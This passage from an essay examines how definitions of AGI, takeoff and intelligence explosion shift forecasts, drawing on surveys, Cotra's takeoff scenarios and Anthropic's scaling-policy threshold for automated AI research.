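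This is part of the original dispute. If Kapoor and Narayanan accepted the sentence, they would have to give up the comparison with electricity. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. If *AI 2027* rejected the sentence, it would lose its main reason for expecting radical change within a decade. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by the *AI 2027* side at the AI Futures Project, likewise traces the biggest disagreement to whether a self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years and make Kapoor and Narayanan's calculations irrelevant.

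A small part of the dispute is verbal. Kapoor and Narayanan regard AGI as "a joint property of the system and its environment". If the word covers the environment too, no laboratory can create AGI alone, however good its models are. The numbering method helps here too. AGI₁ could be a system able to learn any job, and AGI₂ a system that already does those jobs reliably in real offices and hospitals. Everyone could then agree that AGI₂ requires contact with the world, but they would still disagree about whether it would follow AGI₁ within months or decades.

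The remaining disagreement matters for policy. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the bottlenecks, much of that delay will happen without intervention. If they are wrong, a government that relied on the bottlenecks would have very little time to change its policy.

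### How definitions move dates

Forecasts of "general AI" can differ by years because they use different criteria for it. In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, was August 2028 for the first "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

The earlier date requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn an old Atari game. The later date requires it to pass a longer Turing test that includes images and sound, answer expert-level questions, write programs and assemble a model car, which takes skilful control of a robot. Someone who expects AI to outthink every scientist by 2028, but expects robots to remain clumsy until 2032, could accept both dates. A journalist could report either as the year forecasters expect AGI.

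Wording can change forecast dates even when the definitions should give the same answer. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Other questions were about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116.

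The 69-year gap is hard to justify. In both cases, the researchers were supposed to consider what would be possible, whether or not anyone adopted it. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps "task" made people think of something small and testable, while "occupation" made them think of a surgeon or a judge. Anyone who quotes just one of the two dates as the view of AI researchers leaves out a lot.

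AI Impacts also asked researchers about an intelligence explosion, but described the idea without naming it. Researchers read an argument that if AI systems did "nearly all research and development", technological progress could become "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. They rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". In the 2022 survey, which 738 researchers answered, 54 per cent of those who rated the argument gave it more than a 40 per cent chance, compared with 51 per cent in 2016.

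These answers are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT. They also do not show how many researchers expected Good's explosion. The argument was about technology in general, so it is closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse's technology explosion, and it was conditional on AI already doing most of the research. A researcher who expected AI to reach that point only in 2116 could still have called the argument very likely to be correct.

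### Do specialists share a vocabulary?

The best evidence that the problem is small comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers from universities, AI companies and other organisations about AI that automates AI research. They reported that participants used several terms "relatively similarly", including "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement".

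The participants still disagreed about when an intelligence explosion might happen, how fast it would be and what governments should do. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. If they really shared a vocabulary, something other than ambiguous terms must have caused these disagreements.

But the interviewers had supplied part of that vocabulary. When the term "intelligence explosion" first came up, they defined it for the participant as AI developing more advanced AI, which develops still more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process no longer requires people. Two researchers who have just heard the same definition are likely to use the term in the same way. This cannot explain any agreement about "takeoff" or "singularity", which were not on the interviewers' list of definitions.

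The definition also varied. The process results in "exponential growth in AI capabilities" in the paper's list of key terms, but in "explosive growth" that goes "beyond our comprehension" in the notes to the interview questions. The first version is hard to reconcile with its own description, because growth is faster than exponential if each generation arrives sooner than the last and brings at least as large a proportional gain.

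The phrase "relatively similarly" is ambiguous too. It could mean that different people meant the same thing by "takeoff", or that they treated all four terms as near-synonyms, which would be evidence that specialists merge terms, as newspapers do. Field and colleagues made the observation in passing and did not count how each person used each term.

The sample was also small and specialised. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of whom they found by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". The interviews show that such people can discuss the subject without much trouble once someone has defined a central term, but they are weak evidence of how a minister would understand a newspaper article about it.

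### The same AGI date, different futures

People who agree on a date for AGI may still disagree about much of what matters for risk. Cotra recalls in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that arguments about existential risk from AI used to centre on whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century. Now even many sceptics expect it within ten years. Cotra suspects that these sceptics expect AGI soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the world.

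She finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" imprecise, so her question uses neither term. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields then make each calendar year?

Cotra describes three answers:

- On the "fast takeoff" view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes. It then produces inventions that would have taken people centuries, in months, weeks or days.
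- On the "slow takeoff" view, AI must also automate the physical work of making chips and machines before progress can run away. The world becomes unrecognisable within a matter of years, which is hardly what most people would call slow.
- On the view she attributes to most sceptics, research goes modestly faster, or AI merely prevents it from slowing down.

Two forecasts could both put AGI in 2028 but imply very different military risks, because they differ on how fast progress will be afterwards. Suppose one country gets AGI six months before its rival. If each calendar year then brings a hundred years of progress, the leader gains fifty years' worth of weapons research before the rival starts. If each year brings only a year and a half of progress, the leader gains nine months' worth.

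Part of the apparent disagreement is still about definitions. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to define it less strictly, which makes their expected takeoff look longer even if they expect the same events as someone with a stricter definition.

Cotra did not survey the sceptics, so her account of them is a suspicion. She may also give the pace of technology too much weight when she writes that the disagreement is "secretly still mostly about timelines". Two people could both expect a hundred years of progress in one year and still disagree about whether AI would obey its makers. The joint statement, for example, reports agreement that nobody has yet solved alignment but disagreement about how much other controls can do.

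### Anthropic's threshold

In law and in contracts, Chalmers points out, a dispute about a word can be worth having because something depends on the answer. The same is true of a company's safety rules. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, one threshold concerns the automation of AI research. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic will consider it met in either of two cases:

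- Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- There is "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, for reasons that probably relate to automating AI research.

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration by two conditions. First, it must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in "AI aggregate capabilities". This rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant contributions from AI. Second, it must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. A doubling caused by more staff, computing power or general productivity would not count.

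Anthropic reached this wording in stages. An earlier version referred to AI that could "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", a phrase that gives no figure. The February 2026 version referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) chose the first meaning in an update that April.

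The two meanings differ greatly. In one of her estimates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms provide half of all progress and that their pace rises with the square root of research labour. On those assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity makes algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast and total progress only about 1.2 times as fast. By the time METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast, Anthropic's employees had reported a twelvefold gain in productivity. They had reported about half that gain a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* On the rejected reading, the employees' own figures would already put Anthropic several times over the threshold.

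Anthropic had to explain even "double" in a footnote. It uses the word to mean two ordinary years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, doubled progress would bring an 81-fold gain (nine times nine), not the eighteenfold gain a reader might assume.

Anthropic's published position changed quickly in the autumn. In September, according to Mowshowitz, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, a range that starts below the required doubling but includes it. In early November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

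METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day, Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes a doubling, and its judgement that AI was the main cause easily meets a standard that requires only that this be "plausible". However, METR's central estimate from the benchmarks was 1.9, slightly less than a doubling. METR also compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic would have to agree that this was the right baseline.

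McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, promised on 5 November that Anthropic would report within weeks on where it stood, according to ETV Bharat. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on the overall pace of its progress and the abilities it expected later models to have, not on observations of existing ones. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

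Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Cotra and Anthropic now agree on the verdict, but for different reasons. She relied on METR's evidence about what had already happened, while Anthropic relied on what it expected. Either is enough under the policy, which is worded "observe or expect". Without the word "threshold", there is still a factual question about whether the models that existed in October had already doubled the pace of progress.

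Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses the threshold of a doubled pace of progress. When a risk report covers such a model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, at least one outside expert must review the full report. But the pace of progress is a property of a research programme, not of a single model. On a literal reading, Anthropic could meet the threshold without having a "highly capable" model, and the outside review would not be required.

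Another commitment depends on the word "imminently". If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay development as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Because the November determination relied on future models, someone has to decide how soon counts as "imminently", and under the policy that is largely Anthropic.

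### Useful vagueness, evidence and values

More precise wording would not always make a rule better. A red line is a limit that, when crossed, should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One forecaster told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line", the further it moves from the danger it is meant to capture. If the limit were exactly twice the old pace, a company could stay at 1.9 times that pace indefinitely, even though its AI might be nearly as dangerous. A vaguer limit would leave room for judgement, but a company could use that room to judge in its own favour.

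Vague terms can also help people start a conversation. Field and colleagues loosened Eth's definition of ASARA, from AI that could substitute for any remote researcher to AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, so that participants could describe the future they had in mind without being led. Similarly, the joint statement says only that it means "something like" humans in the cloud, which was precise enough to reveal how much agreement there was.

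Many disagreements come from evidence that the parties do not share, so a glossary would not help settle them. In the interviews, one researcher with experience inside the companies recalled hearing arguments that AI would stall and then seeing them proved wrong. Academics had seen decades of promises about AI come to nothing. Some sceptical participants added that companies have investors to impress, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a confident researcher has seen better evidence or has stronger incentives. Redactions like those in METR's report make this harder.

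People who agree about the danger can also disagree about what to do because their values differ. Twenty of the 25 researchers placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the participants were split over whether red lines were a good idea. Some worried that a limit set too early would prevent useful discoveries. Others doubted that anyone could enforce one without intolerable surveillance. How much progress or privacy to give up for a smaller chance of disaster is partly a moral question, so people could answer it differently even if they defined every term the same way.

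People can also agree about policy without agreeing about the future. The joint statement, written by people who expect very different things from automated AI research, calls for independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and government monitoring for rapid progress made in secret.
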